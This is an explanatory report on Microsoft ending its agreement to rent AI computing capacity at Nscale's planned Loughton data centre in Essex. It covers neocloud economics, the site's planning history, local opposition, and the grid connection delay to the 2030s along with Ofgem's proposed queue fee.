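# Microsoft's withdrawal from Nscale's planned data centre at Loughton, October 2026

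## The withdrawal and the companies involved

In October 2026 Microsoft ended its agreement to rent AI computing capacity at a data centre that the British company Nscale plans to build in Loughton, a town in Essex just north-east of London. Grid officials had told Nscale that the site would not get an adequate power supply until the 2030s. Nscale mainly rents out AI chips, and Microsoft is one of its two largest customers. The news broke while Nscale was preparing its initial public offering in New York.

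### The reports and the statements

The Telegraph reported on Sunday 18 October that Microsoft had recently terminated the Loughton agreement after repeated delays to the project, according to a Reuters summary published by The Express Tribune as *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports* (2026). The BBC then reported the same, according to Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*. The BBC described Microsoft as funding a supercomputer at Loughton, while the Telegraph described it as renting capacity. Both descriptions refer to the same installation, a cluster of about 23,000 Nvidia chips that Nscale was to house and Microsoft was to use.

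Microsoft at first made no comment to the Telegraph and declined requests for comment from Reuters and the BBC. It confirmed the withdrawal on Monday 19 October, according to an AFP story published by BNN Bloomberg as *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). A spokesperson said that the decision "relates to a single site" and that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with Nscale.

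Nscale gave much the same statement to everyone who asked. It said it remained committed to Loughton and to the UK, was looking at other power sources for the site and at other British locations, and had a "strong and long-term" relationship with Microsoft. It added that "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue has no impact on our other contracts". Nscale and Microsoft are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, where a shortage of grid capacity around London can have no direct effect, though those sites could have other problems.

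A person familiar with the deals told AFP that Loughton made up only a small portion of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale. Chip counts support this description. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists Microsoft contracts for 52,000 chips in Norway, about 104,000 in Texas and 12,600 in Portugal. The 23,040 chips planned for Loughton make up about 12% of the total for all four locations. This is a rough measure because chips of different generations differ in price and power.

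None of the first reports gave a reason for Microsoft's decision. Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*, pointed out that the Telegraph had not given one, and Microsoft's statement to AFP limited the scope of the decision without explaining it. Several headline writers supplied a reason themselves. The page title of Eastern Eye's *Why Microsoft Is Abandoning Plans for a UK AI Data Centre* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to "power shortages", and Windows Central's headline, *Microsoft's latest AI data center problem isn't AI, it's electricity*, also links it to power.

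They were inferring the cause from the grid delay, which is a reasonable guess. Nscale brought up the grid when reporters asked about Microsoft, and a customer expecting chips in early 2027 has little use for a building that won't have power until the next decade. But the grid delay had been public since July, three months before Microsoft's exit became known, and a missed contract deadline or a change in Microsoft's own plans would fit the same order of events.

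The withdrawal leaves the Loughton data centre without a known customer. Microsoft was the only customer the companies had publicly announced, according to a Guardian report cited in EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). UK Power Networks, which runs the local electricity network, told the Guardian it could not comment on an individual project.

### Nscale

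Nscale began as part of Arkon Energy, a company that provided infrastructure for cryptocurrency mining, in which operators run large numbers of computers to earn new digital coins. It became a separate company in 2024 to meet the demand for data centres that could handle AI. Both businesses need sites with plenty of electricity and cooling, but AI chips cost far more than mining machines, and customers expect them to run without interruption.

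The Australian businessman Josh Payne runs Nscale from Britain, and its major investors include Nvidia, the computer maker Dell and the Norwegian energy and industrial conglomerate Aker, as Eastern Eye reported in March 2026. Aker led a $1.1 billion funding round in September 2025, joined by Nvidia, the investment firm Point72 and the telecoms company Nokia. According to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025), Aker contributed $285 million and ended up with a 9.3% stake. Part of that contribution was land in Norway for a planned data centre. Nvidia also supplies Nscale's chips, so some of the money Nscale raises goes back to Nvidia as sales revenue.

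If Aker's $285 million paid for its whole stake, the September 2025 funding round valued Nscale at about $3.1 billion. According to The Information, Nscale said in March 2026 that it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion. That was nearly five times the September estimate. Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive and former British deputy prime minister, joined the board at the same time. Nscale also hired Nidhi Chappell from Microsoft as president.

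Nscale's revenue was still small, at roughly $33 million in 2025, about $37 million in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $100 million in the second, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. The company lost $1 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026, Ingham reported from its prospectus. The prospectus also listed $103.4 billion of active and contracted business, most of it still undelivered.

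### How a neocloud works

Journalists and investors call Nscale a neocloud, meaning a company whose main business is renting out large clusters of AI chips, often to bigger technology companies. Its competitors include CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda. Established cloud companies such as Microsoft also rent out computing power, but they offer storage, databases, office software and many other services as well.

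The chips in Nscale's contracts are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, which requires many simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI model requires the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale, and most AI models now run on GPUs.

Developers state the size of an AI data centre in megawatts (MW), a unit of electrical power, because the electricity supply limits how many chips a building can run. A thousand megawatts make one gigawatt (GW). At Loughton, Nscale planned 23,040 GPUs on an initial 50 MW, with room to grow to 90 MW, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). In Texas, it planned about 104,000 GPUs on up to 240 MW, according to *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (Bloomberg, 2025). Both plans allow a little over two kilowatts for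 each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment, somewhat less than a British electric kettle draws.

A neocloud's first task is to secure that power. It looks for a site that has a grid connection or can get one soon. A grid connection is the right and the physical equipment to draw a stated amount of electricity from the network by a stated date. The neocloud may buy or lease the site. Nscale leases its Texas site from Ionic Digital.

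It also needs an anchor tenant, the main customer whose commitment justifies building a site and helps to finance it. Lenders are wary of paying for tens of thousands of chips in the hope that someone will want them, and are readier to lend against a multi-year contract with a company like Microsoft. The trade publication DCD used the term for Microsoft's role at Loughton in *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*.

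Once a customer has signed, the neocloud borrows money, builds or fits out the building, and buys and installs the GPUs. Dina noted that many neoclouds are borrowing heavily for this. Rent begins when the customer can use the chips, and over the life of the contract the rent has to repay the loans, cover the running costs and leave a profit. Sacra puts the Texas contract at up to $14 billion, or about $135,000 per GPU.

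Neoclouds are particularly vulnerable to delay because they spend most of the money before the first rent arrives. Each month of delay adds cost without income. Operators that miss an agreed delivery date sometimes also have to compensate the customer, as Sifted explained in its July 2026 coverage of Loughton. Late delivery is common. Sifted cited an estimate from the research provider Sightline Climate that 26% of data centre capacity ran late in 2025.

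Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic together account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts, according to the prospectus figures that Dina reported. Each delay affects a company more when it has few customers.

### Why Microsoft rents

Microsoft's reason for renting from Nscale was more likely speed than a lower price, since Microsoft owns data centres around the world and can borrow more cheaply than a company founded in 2024. A neocloud that already has a site and a grid connection can provide working chips sooner than Microsoft could by starting on a new site. EconoTimes reported that the Loughton GPUs were to support Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft rents computing to other organisations. Microsoft would therefore have been supplying its customers with capacity rented from Nscale.

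Renting also makes it easier for Microsoft to change its plans, which it has done often. In early 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen found that it had dropped data centre projects totalling about 2 GW in the US and Europe over six months, partly by cancelling and deferring leases. Silicon UK reported that the analysts attributed this to an oversupply of capacity relative to Microsoft's demand forecast, and partly to its decision not to take on some model training for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

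By mid-October of the same year, Microsoft had signed four deals with Nscale in two months. In April 2026 it agreed to rent 30,000 more chips at a campus in Narvik, in the Norwegian Arctic, that was first intended for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

A company whose needs change that much within eighteen months has a reason to let others own some of the buildings. The TD Cowen analysts were looking at Microsoft's leases in general, so their findings are only indirect evidence of why it uses Nscale. A long rental contract still binds the customer for as long as the neocloud delivers. But if a site falls through, the neocloud is left with the land and the unfinished building. Nscale still holds the Loughton site and must find a source of power and a new tenant for it.

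### Dates, September 2025 to December 2026

- 16 September 2025: Microsoft announces $30 billion of investment in the UK between 2025 and 2028, including a supercomputer with Nscale. The two companies' commitment to Loughton forms part of the announcement in Electronic Specifier's *Nscale commits to UK AI sector, building biggest supercomputer with Microsoft*.
- 25 September 2025: Nscale announces its $1.1 billion funding round. With a second round in October the total passes $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Is Said to Eye $2 Billion Funding Round* (2026).
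- 15 October 2025: Nscale announces the Texas contract with Microsoft.
- March 2026: Nscale raises $2 billion, and Clegg and Sandberg join its board.
- April 2026: OpenAI pauses Stargate UK, a computing project for which Nscale was its British partner, and cites high energy costs, as reported in Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’* (2026).
- 15 April 2026: Nscale announces that Microsoft will rent the additional chips at Narvik.
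- July 2026: News outlets report that the grid cannot connect Loughton in time for its planned opening, among them The Next Web, in The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*.
- 29 July 2026: Ofgem, the energy regulator, opens a consultation on fees to deter speculative data centre projects from holding places in the queue for grid connections.
- August 2026: Anthropic agrees to spend about $45 billion on Nscale computing over six years.
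- 18 September 2026: Nscale files for a listing on the New York Stock Exchange, as Deutscher reported in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (2026).
- 18 October 2026: The Telegraph reports that Microsoft has ended the Loughton agreement.
- 19 October 2026: Microsoft confirms the withdrawal.
- 10 November 2026: The Telegraph reports that Nscale's executives are considering a delay to the listing until 2027. Reuters cannot immediately verify this, according to its story in KSEV Radio's *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026).
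- 4 December 2026: The Chinese outlet Jiemian reports that Nscale has put the listing off to 2027, with March the likeliest month, in a story carried as Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026).

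## The Loughton site from its announcement to October 2026

Nscale plans to build on a scaffolding yard in Langston Road, near Debden Underground station. The street also has a Travelodge, a BMW showroom and a retail park. Plans for a data centre there are older than Nscale. The company took over a scheme that a scaffolding firm had already submitted to the council, then enlarged it. It had probably not started on the building by October 2026.

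### A scaffolding yard with planning permission

Epping Forest District Council decides planning applications in Loughton. Its current outline permission for the yard (EPF/1165/22) renews a data centre scheme from 2019, according to Loughton Town Council's minutes, *Planning and Licensing Committee 27 April 2026* (2026). Planning permission in England normally lapses if nobody starts work within a few years, so the renewal suggests that the first scheme had not been built.

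Alandale Scaffolding, whose name council papers use for the yard, made the second application. *Plans For a Three-story Data Facility in Loughton, Northeast London* (Oladimeji, 2023) reported that the firm proposed a three-storey building of 185,150 square feet (about 17,200 square metres), with offices, an electrical substation and screened machinery on the roof. Alandale did not say who would use the data centre or how much power it would draw, but it gave the local power supply, fibre links and security as reasons for choosing the site.

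The district granted outline permission in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre*. Outline permission settles whether a developer may build and leaves some of the design for later approval. Here it fixed the building's access, layout and scale, but not its appearance or landscaping.

In January 2025, Nscale announced that it had bought the site as part of a plan to invest $2.5 billion in British data centres over three years. The site could already support 50 MW and later 90 MW, according to the announcement carried in Digitalisation World's *AI hyperscaler, Nscale, to invest $2.5 billion in the UK*. Planning permission and power were the site's main attractions for Nscale, which hoped to open a data centre within two years.

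### Chips, computing power and cost

In September 2025 Nscale and Microsoft announced that the site would hold 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, which they said would make it Britain's largest AI supercomputer. Nvidia sells these chips in cabinets of 72, so the site would need 320 cabinets. Fast links between the cabinets allow thousands of chips to work together on one model.

By a rough calculation, the Loughton cluster could have trained GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, in about ten days. Each of its 23,040 GB300 chips can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers that developers often use in training, which gives the cluster a maximum of about 5.8 × 10^19 a second. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the maximum is a reasonable result. At that rate the cluster would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations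 a day. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. A model that needed five times as many would take about seven weeks.

Microsoft wanted the chips for its Azure cloud service, so it would more likely have divided them among many customers than used them all for one training run.

The largest American clusters are much bigger. Elon Musk's company xAI said in 2025 that its Colossus site in Memphis had about 200,000 GPUs, nearly nine times as many as Nscale planned for Loughton. Most were older chips that each do about 40% as much work, so Colossus had roughly three or four times Loughton's planned computing power. Late in 2025 Epoch AI expected several American sites to pass 1 GW during 2026, twenty times Loughton's first 50 MW. Nscale plans 2 GW in West Virginia by the first half of 2028, according to The Information.

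The number and type of chips planned for Loughton have changed. Data Center Map's entry *Nscale Loughton* still lists an earlier plan for up to 45,000 GB200s, the model before the GB300. That number probably refers to the full 90 MW, which would allow 2 kilowatts per chip, about the same as in the later plan. On 50 MW, each chip would get only 1.1 kilowatts. In March 2026 Nscale said it would install Nvidia's next generation, the Vera Rubin 200, but gave no new count. Wheatley and others were still using the figure of 23,040 in October, so it is unclear how many Vera Rubin chips Nscale intended to buy.

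In its own announcement, which is the better guide to what it promised, Nscale pledged $2.5 billion, or about £2 billion, for data centres across the UK, of which Loughton was only the first. Reporters usually give £2 billion as the cost of Loughton alone. Ingham, for example, wrote that Nscale had pledged that sum to build and open the site.

The 50 MW first phase at Loughton could still use up the whole national budget. The Information estimates that Nvidia-powered servers cost upwards of $50 billion per gigawatt, or at least $2.5 billion for 50 MW.

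The £22 billion in the headline of BTW Media's *Nscale and Microsoft £22bn AI project delayed to 2027 after redesign* is the value in pounds of Microsoft's entire $30 billion British investment programme, of which Loughton was one part.

Ingham says the site will have 250 permanent jobs once it opens. If Loughton does cost £2 billion, that is one job for every £8 million spent. This ratio is low but normal for data centres, where most of the money goes on equipment.

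### The taller building

Early in 2026 Nscale sought approval for a larger building. It applied under section 73 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, which lets a developer change the conditions of an existing permission without starting again. One condition required the building to follow a set of drawings, which Nscale wanted to replace.

The new drawings increased the footprint by 8%, the height by 50% and the volume by 55%, according to Loughton Town Council's minutes, *Planning and Licensing Committee 16 March 2026* (2026). Councillors also put the increase in capacity at 50% and complained that the developer had removed some tree screening. They calculated that the building would be more than 1.5 times as high as the Higgins building at 1 Langston Road.

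The district council decides planning applications, but the town council can comment on them. The town council's committee accepted that the principle of a data centre on the site might already be established, but it objected to the changes and called for a new full application. It wanted independently verified evidence that the data centre would not strain the local grid or raise residents' costs, and firm commitments on renewable energy. It also asked for assurances about water supplies and wildlife, and for enforceable measures against noise and light.

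The objection came from a committee of seven elected councillors, not from council officers, as Eastern Eye and Data Centre Review both reported. Data Centre Review warned that a new planning application could seriously delay the project, but Nscale did not need one. The variation had been approved by 20 July, according to the minutes in Loughton Town Council's *Planning and Licensing Committee 20 July 2026* (2026).

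BTW Media reported that the investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to the council in strong support of the data centre, which he linked to Britain's technology partnership with the United States. There is no evidence that the letter changed the outcome. The scheme already had outline permission, which made it hard for the council to refuse a data centre there outright.

In June 2026 the government also took away the district's sole right to decide major planning applications, according to Loughton Town Council's *PLANNING NEW AGENDA 22 June 2026* (2026). Developers there can apply to the national Planning Inspectorate instead. Permissions the district has already granted still stand, but if Nscale needed a new one, it could apply to either body.

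### Local opposition and support

Public opposition grew after the March meeting, when the committee had two letters objecting to the larger building. By 20 July campaigners had a petition with more than 2,000 signatures and the support of the local MP, Neil Hudson. That evening 34 members of the public came to the committee's meeting, some of them because of a garden dispute. Loughton Town Council recorded that councillors told residents the district had already granted permission, and explained where to send objections to the remaining details.

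Kay Anderson's Change.org petition, *BAN DATA CENTRES WITHIN 10 MILES OF EPPING FOREST*, had 10,775 signatures by 3 December 2026. It may be the petition that councillors discussed in July. The total is a poor measure of how many people in Loughton oppose Nscale's building, because people can sign from anywhere and Anderson is campaigning against three proposed data centres, at Loughton, at North Weald and near Chigwell.

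Anderson, who has lived in the area since childhood, expects higher electricity bills, low water pressure, constant noise and harm to the wildlife of Epping Forest, a legally protected ancient woodland. Anderson also says nobody carried out an environmental impact assessment for the site.

At full power, a 50 MW data centre would use as much electricity as about 160,000 average British homes, assuming 2,700 kilowatt-hours a year for each. That demand explains the concern about electricity and why councillors asked for evidence. Local bills would not necessarily rise, however, because Britain spreads many of its network costs over areas far larger than one town.

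Anderson says that neither the council nor Thames Water knows how much water the site would use. Data Center Map lists liquid cooling for the building but not the type of system, which would affect water use. A closed system can reuse the same liquid for years, while one that cools by evaporation needs a steady supply.

One of Anderson's claims looks wrong for a site of this size. Citing the Cambridge researcher Andrea Marinoni, Anderson says that people within six or seven miles of the data centres will see temperatures rise by at least 3.6°F (2°C). Almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, but 50 MW spread over a circle six miles in radius is less than 0.2 watts per square metre, while sunlight in southern England averages more than 100. The data centre could noticeably warm the air beside the building, but it could not heat the whole district by 2°C.

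Most of the documented support came from outside Loughton, from Nscale and the government. The 250 jobs are the clearest local benefit. Langston Road is already a commercial street, so a large building may be less contentious there than on open land, but the councillors complained mainly about the data centre's size and demand for power.

### The opening dates

Nscale gave three dates for Loughton before the grid delay became public. The first is in Data Center Map's entry on the original plan, and the other two are in Nscale's later statements.

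| When | Expected date | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 plan | Site opens in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Nscale's plan, as listed by Data Center Map |
| September 2025 | 23,040 GPUs in place by the first quarter of 2027 | Nscale, according to Wheatley |
| March 2026 | Construction starts in the second quarter of 2026 and the site opens in the second quarter of 2027 | Nscale, in a statement quoted by Eastern Eye |
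| July 2026 | No new date, as power would arrive too late for a 2027 opening | The Next Web |
| October 2026 | No new date, as the grid connection would not come until the 2030s | Ingham |

The first two dates are compatible, because a data centre can open before all its chips arrive. This may be why, in March 2026, Data Centre Review still described the end of 2026 as Nscale's previous target, six months after Nscale had scheduled the GPUs for 2027.

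In March Nscale attributed the delay to its decision to use Vera Rubin chips. That explanation is plausible but incomplete. New chips can require changes to power and cooling, and Nscale was also asking for a taller building at the time. But Data Centre Review found that the site was still in use as a scaffolding yard, so Nscale could hardly have finished a three-storey data centre there by December, whichever chips it chose.

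Some reports confused the start of construction with the site's opening. BTW Media wrote that the redesign had delayed construction until 2027, while Data Centre Review gave early 2027 as the new completion date. Nscale said construction would begin in the spring of 2026 and the site would be operating a year later. Even that schedule would have been quick for a building that still needed several approvals.

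From July onwards, the problem was getting enough power. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft is no longer involved in a planned UK AI data center*, Nscale had heard that an adequate supply would not be available until 2030. Most other outlets wrote "the 2030s", which could mean a much longer wait.

### The site after Microsoft's withdrawal

Nscale appears not to have begun the main building by October 2026. In March it said it was working on site investigation and permits. In April the district council was considering plans to deal with contaminated land, and in July it still had to approve details on archaeology and on designing the building to deter crime. Councils usually want contamination and archaeology settled before major digging starts, so Nscale probably missed its target of starting construction by the end of June. Reporters covering Microsoft's exit in October still called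 the data centre "planned".

The planning permission is for a new building, although Eastern Eye wrote in March that Nscale would convert an old scaffolding warehouse. There is therefore no half-finished conversion for another tenant to take over.

A long wait for power could also cause the planning permission to lapse. Under the usual rules for outline permission, a developer must begin work within two years of getting approval for the last of the reserved details. If Nscale got that approval in 2026, it would have to start by 2028. Digging foundations can be enough to prevent a permission from lapsing, so Nscale would not have to finish the building before it had electricity. But it would have to either spend some money on a site without a customer or apply again later.

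Nscale still intends to build at Loughton, using another source of power. Generating electricity on the site would probably require further planning permission, because the district approved a data centre with a substation. In its October statement, Nscale gave no new opening date and named no customer to replace Microsoft.

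## Why grid power for Loughton was put back to the 2030s

Nscale expected grid power at Loughton by the end of 2026. By late September the local network operator had reportedly told it not to expect an adequate supply until the early 2030s, at least three years late. Nscale blames a "London-wide grid issue". If that is right, the shortage is probably in the high-voltage network that feeds the capital, and Nscale could do little at its Langston Road site to fix it.

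### How a large site gets connected

Electricity reaches a site like Loughton through two networks. National Grid owns the transmission network in England and Wales, which carries power over long distances at 275,000 or 400,000 volts. At large substations called grid supply points, transformers lower the voltage and pass the power to a local distribution network. UK Power Networks owns the distribution network in London and in the east and south-east of England.

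Two public bodies oversee the companies. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances supply and demand, plans the national network and manages the queue for transmission capacity. Ofgem, the regulator, sets the rules for connections and limits what the network companies may spend and charge.

A developer who wants 90 MW normally applies to the distribution company, although the biggest data centres connect directly to the transmission network. The application states where the power is needed, how much and by when. Engineers then model the network under bad conditions, such as a cold winter evening with an important transformer out of service. If the network could still supply everyone, the new site can connect fairly soon. Otherwise, the engineers work out what the company would have to build first.

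The distribution company replies, usually within about three months, with an offer that sets a price and a date and lists the work that must be done before the connection. Since 2023, new customers have generally paid for equipment that only they use, while electricity customers as a whole have paid most of the cost of reinforcing the shared local network.

A large new load can also overload the transmission network. In that case UK Power Networks has to ask NESO for more capacity at the grid supply point, and National Grid designs and builds the equipment needed to provide it. The customer's connection date then depends on the building programmes of both UK Power Networks and National Grid, although the customer has a contract only with UK Power Networks.

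Once the developer accepts the offer, the project joins the connection queue, the list of projects waiting for network capacity. For years the network companies gave out capacity in order of application, so a developer with little more than a drawing could hold a place ahead of one that was ready to build. Ofgem has been speeding up the move to a "first ready and needed, first connected" rule, according to the Greater London Authority. In *The energy nexus*, the law firm BCLP doubted that developers could plan around the reforms, because it was unclear when the changes would take effect, how much capacity they would free, or which projects would count as strategically needed.

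Reinforcement usually takes the longest. National Grid's *Why it's needed* explains that the existing substation in the Iver area, west of London, has no room for new connections, so the company plans another at Uxbridge Moor to serve several data centres and a smaller network operator. A new substation needs land, planning consent and transformers, which manufacturers can take years to deliver. Engineers also have to switch off parts of the network to connect the new equipment, and they can do that only when the remaining lines can carry the load.

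The last step is energisation, when the network company has tested the equipment and the site can draw power.

National Grid is legally obliged to connect customers who ask, which entitles a developer to an offer but not to an early date. This explains why reports on Loughton seem to contradict each other. The Next Web wrote that Nscale had won a 90 MW connection, while Pratty wrote in *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) that the site was still awaiting one. Nscale probably had an accepted offer and a place in the queue, but no electricity.

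### Loughton's connection

The power supply at Loughton was due by the end of 2026, according to Ingham, though in January 2025 Nscale had described the site as already able to support 50 MW. The site was a scaffolding yard and would not have had the equipment for that much power, so Nscale was most likely referring to capacity that a network company had reserved or offered.

The first public sign of trouble was Pratty's story in Sifted on 13 July 2026. It reported that Nscale had learned its 90 MW of grid power would not arrive in time for the planned opening in 2027, and that it was talking to the Californian company Bloom Energy about generating power on the site. The Next Web repeated this and attributed the news to National Grid. Neither story gave a new date.

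The new date was public by 29 September, when Euronews published *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). Ingham wrongly credits the Telegraph with first reporting it on 18 October, almost three weeks later.

Reporters disagree about who gave Nscale the date. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) refers to "grid officials", and Dina to "authorities". Only a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar article, InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), names UK Power Networks. This account is second-hand but plausible, because UK Power Networks would normally handle a 90 MW connection in Essex and would pass on to Nscale any delay from the transmission network above it. The Next Web names a different company, possibly because British journalists often write "the National Grid"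 when they mean the whole electricity system.

According to InternetUA, National Grid told the Guardian in general terms that it was working with NESO, the distribution operators and customers to speed up connections where possible.

None of these reports names the substation that would serve Loughton or the work that must be finished before the site can connect, and none explains why the date moved from the end of 2026 by more than three years. National Grid or UK Power Networks may have fallen behind on a reinforcement project, the original date may have depended on work that nobody had yet approved, or NESO may have reordered the queue as it applied the new rules. Connection contracts are normally private, so an outsider cannot check whether the offer treated the 2026 date as a firm commitment or an estimate.

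It is also unclear how much power the site could get before the 2030s. The July stories are about the full 90 MW, but Nscale's first phase needed 50 MW, and the later reports refer to an "adequate" or "necessary" supply. UK Power Networks might be able to deliver 10 or 20 MW much sooner, which would be enough to run a useful data centre but not the 23,040-chip cluster Nscale had promised Microsoft.

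Loughton's town councillors were worried about strain on the local grid. The connection process gives existing customers some protection against this, because the network company must not connect a load that its equipment cannot carry. When capacity is short, the new customer has to wait.

### What "London-wide" probably means

About 1.7 GW of the UK's 2.4 GW of data centres are within 20 miles of London, according to Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid*. This area, which includes Loughton, has few large power stations, so most of its electricity has to come in over a limited number of transmission lines.

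A new data centre on one side of the city can add to the flow on lines that also serve customers elsewhere. A site may therefore have to wait even if its local substation has room for 90 MW, because the transmission network behind it does not. This is the most natural reading of Nscale's phrase, since a shortage of capacity in a local cable or transformer would not be a London-wide problem.

The Greater London Authority calls energy the most critical constraint on the growth of London's data centres and reports that new connections may take 7 to 13 years, compared with 3 to 7 in other European markets. The date of the application for Loughton's full 90 MW is unknown. If somebody applied in early 2023, when the scaffolding firm's plans became public, a wait of that length would end between 2030 and 2036. If Nscale applied when it announced the purchase in January 2025, the wait would end between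 2032 and 2038. Both ranges fit the 2030s date that Nscale was given. The date originally promised, the end of 2026, is well before either range and may have relied on capacity that somebody had reserved much earlier.

The Authority finds the transmission limits "particularly in West London", where many data centres have been built in Slough, Hayes and Iver. But Loughton is on the other side of the capital, to the north-east, where the shortage is not nearly as well documented as the one in the west.

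National Grid is raising the voltage of a 14-kilometre line near Loughton from 275,000 to 400,000 volts. The line runs from Waltham Cross, about six miles from the data centre site, to Tottenham. At the same current, the higher voltage lets it carry about 45% more power. The government approved the scheme in 2014, yet in October 2025 National Grid was still asking Epping Forest District Council to approve details of a haul road for construction vehicles, in planning application *EPF/2226/25*. There is no evidence that Nscale's connection depends on this line, but the project shows how long such work can take even after National Grid has permission.

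### The queue and Ofgem's proposed fee

The queue to connect new electricity users to Britain's grid tripled in seven months, from 41 GW of contracted offers in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, Ingham reported. Ofgem said that data centres accounted for at least 80 GW, according to the same report. InternetUA relayed a later count of 315 data centres waiting for 73 GW in June 2026. For comparison, Britain's demand peaks at about 45 GW on a winter evening. InternetUA describes that figure as total national capacity, but the combined capacity of Britain's power stations and wind and solar farms is much higher.

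Developers will not build most of this. NESO told Parliament that requests exceeded 70 GW, but that it expected only about 5.2 GW of data centres to have connections by 2030. Electric Insights puts today's total at 2.4 GW, so this would add about 2.8 GW, or 4% of the 73 GW in the queue. NESO stresses that the outcome is very uncertain, because projects drop out and new data centres take years to reach full load.

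Some of the excess is speculation. Investors secure land and a connection date in the hope of selling both to a data centre operator, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026). A connection date can be very valuable. In a planning appeal over a site in Slough, for example, O'Reilly argued for the developer in *Proof of evidence* that its secured grid connections would let it meet an urgent need quickly. Speculative projects that are never built still reduce what the network can offer later applicants, because engineers have to count the power reserved for them.

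On 29 July 2026 Ofgem proposed that large data centres pay a commitment fee of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. A data centre would get the money back when its connection was energised, but lose it if it left the connection queue early. For a 90 MW connection like Loughton's, the fee would be between £21.4 million and £64.1 million. For the first 50 MW alone, it would be between £11.9 million and £35.6 million.

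Ofgem puts the fee at 2.5% to 7.5% of average project costs, which implies an average cost of £9.5 million per megawatt. At that rate a 90 MW data centre would cost £855 million, less than half of the £2 billion usually given for Loughton. Ofgem's average probably covers the building and its electrical equipment but not the chips. Nscale's fee would have been between 1% and 3% of the £2 billion.

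Microsoft could pay these sums far more easily than a speculator could. If all 80 GW of data centres in the 2025 queue had to pay, the total would be between £19 billion and £57 billion. Many would leave the queue, which is the purpose of the fee.

There are reasonable objections to the fee. A speculator who expects to sell the site can treat it as a loan, since the buyer can repay it and later collect the refund. A small developer with a sound project may find it harder to raise the money than a rich developer with a poor one. Developers also have to wait longer for their refund if the network company is late. If Nscale borrowed £64 million at 8% a year, each year of delay would cost it about £5 million in interest, through no fault of its own. A developer whose customer left because of a grid delay could also forfeit the fee by abandoning the project, unless Ofgem made an exception. A fair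 version would refund all or part of the fee when the network company misses its connection date by several years.

The consultation closed on 16 September, and Ingham was still describing the fee as a proposal a month later.

### Whether a fee or priority would have helped Loughton

Ofgem's proposed fee would probably have come too late to help Loughton much, since Nscale knew its power would be delayed before Ofgem proposed it. To help with a 2027 opening, a fee would have had to clear the queue years earlier, before UK Power Networks and National Grid decided which reinforcements to build and in what order.

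Even an earlier fee could have helped Nscale only if speculative projects had reserved capacity behind the same grid supply point or on the same lines into London. Their departure could then have let Nscale move up the queue. If real customers already use all the capacity, as at Iver, removing speculative projects frees none, and everyone has to wait for a new substation or a stronger line. It is unclear from Nscale's description of the problem which situation applies at Loughton.

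Giving priority to projects that are ready would have been more useful. In the summer of 2026 Nscale had the land, outline planning permission, Microsoft as a customer and the support of ministers. Construction had not begun, but the project was far ahead of a typical speculative scheme. A rule that favoured such projects could have given it the next available capacity in the area. The government already plans faster connections for its AI Growth Zones, areas it has chosen for data centres.

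Giving one project priority for a grid connection makes another customer wait longer. Around London, that customer could be a housing estate, a hospital or a rival data centre. Priority also cannot make a transmission line quicker to build.

Microsoft's exit leaves Loughton with permission and a place in the queue but no known customer, which makes it look more like the projects that Ofgem wants to discourage. A strict readiness test might now count against Nscale. If Ofgem applied its fee to existing connections as well as new ones, Nscale would have to decide whether to put up tens of millions of pounds to keep its place for a data centre that might open after 2030.

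### Other ways to power the site

Nscale is one of many developers looking for alternatives to a full grid connection. According to The Next Web, developers of more than 100 British projects are considering gas generation while they wait to be connected. BCLP notes that developers also look at alternatives for reasons other than grid shortages.

The costs and times below are rough estimates for 50 MW, based on typical prices and British planning procedures.

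| Option | Cost | Time until it works | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engines | £50 million to £80 million, plus fuel | Two to four years | Planning consent, an environmental permit and a large gas connection |
| Fuel cells | £100 million to £150 million, plus fuel | One to three years | Planning consent and a large gas connection |
| Batteries with four hours of storage | £30 million to £60 million, plus electricity | One to two years | Planning permission and a grid supply to charge them |
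| Grid connection that the operator can curtail | Little extra equipment, but some lost computing time | Months to a few years | Spare network capacity at most hours |

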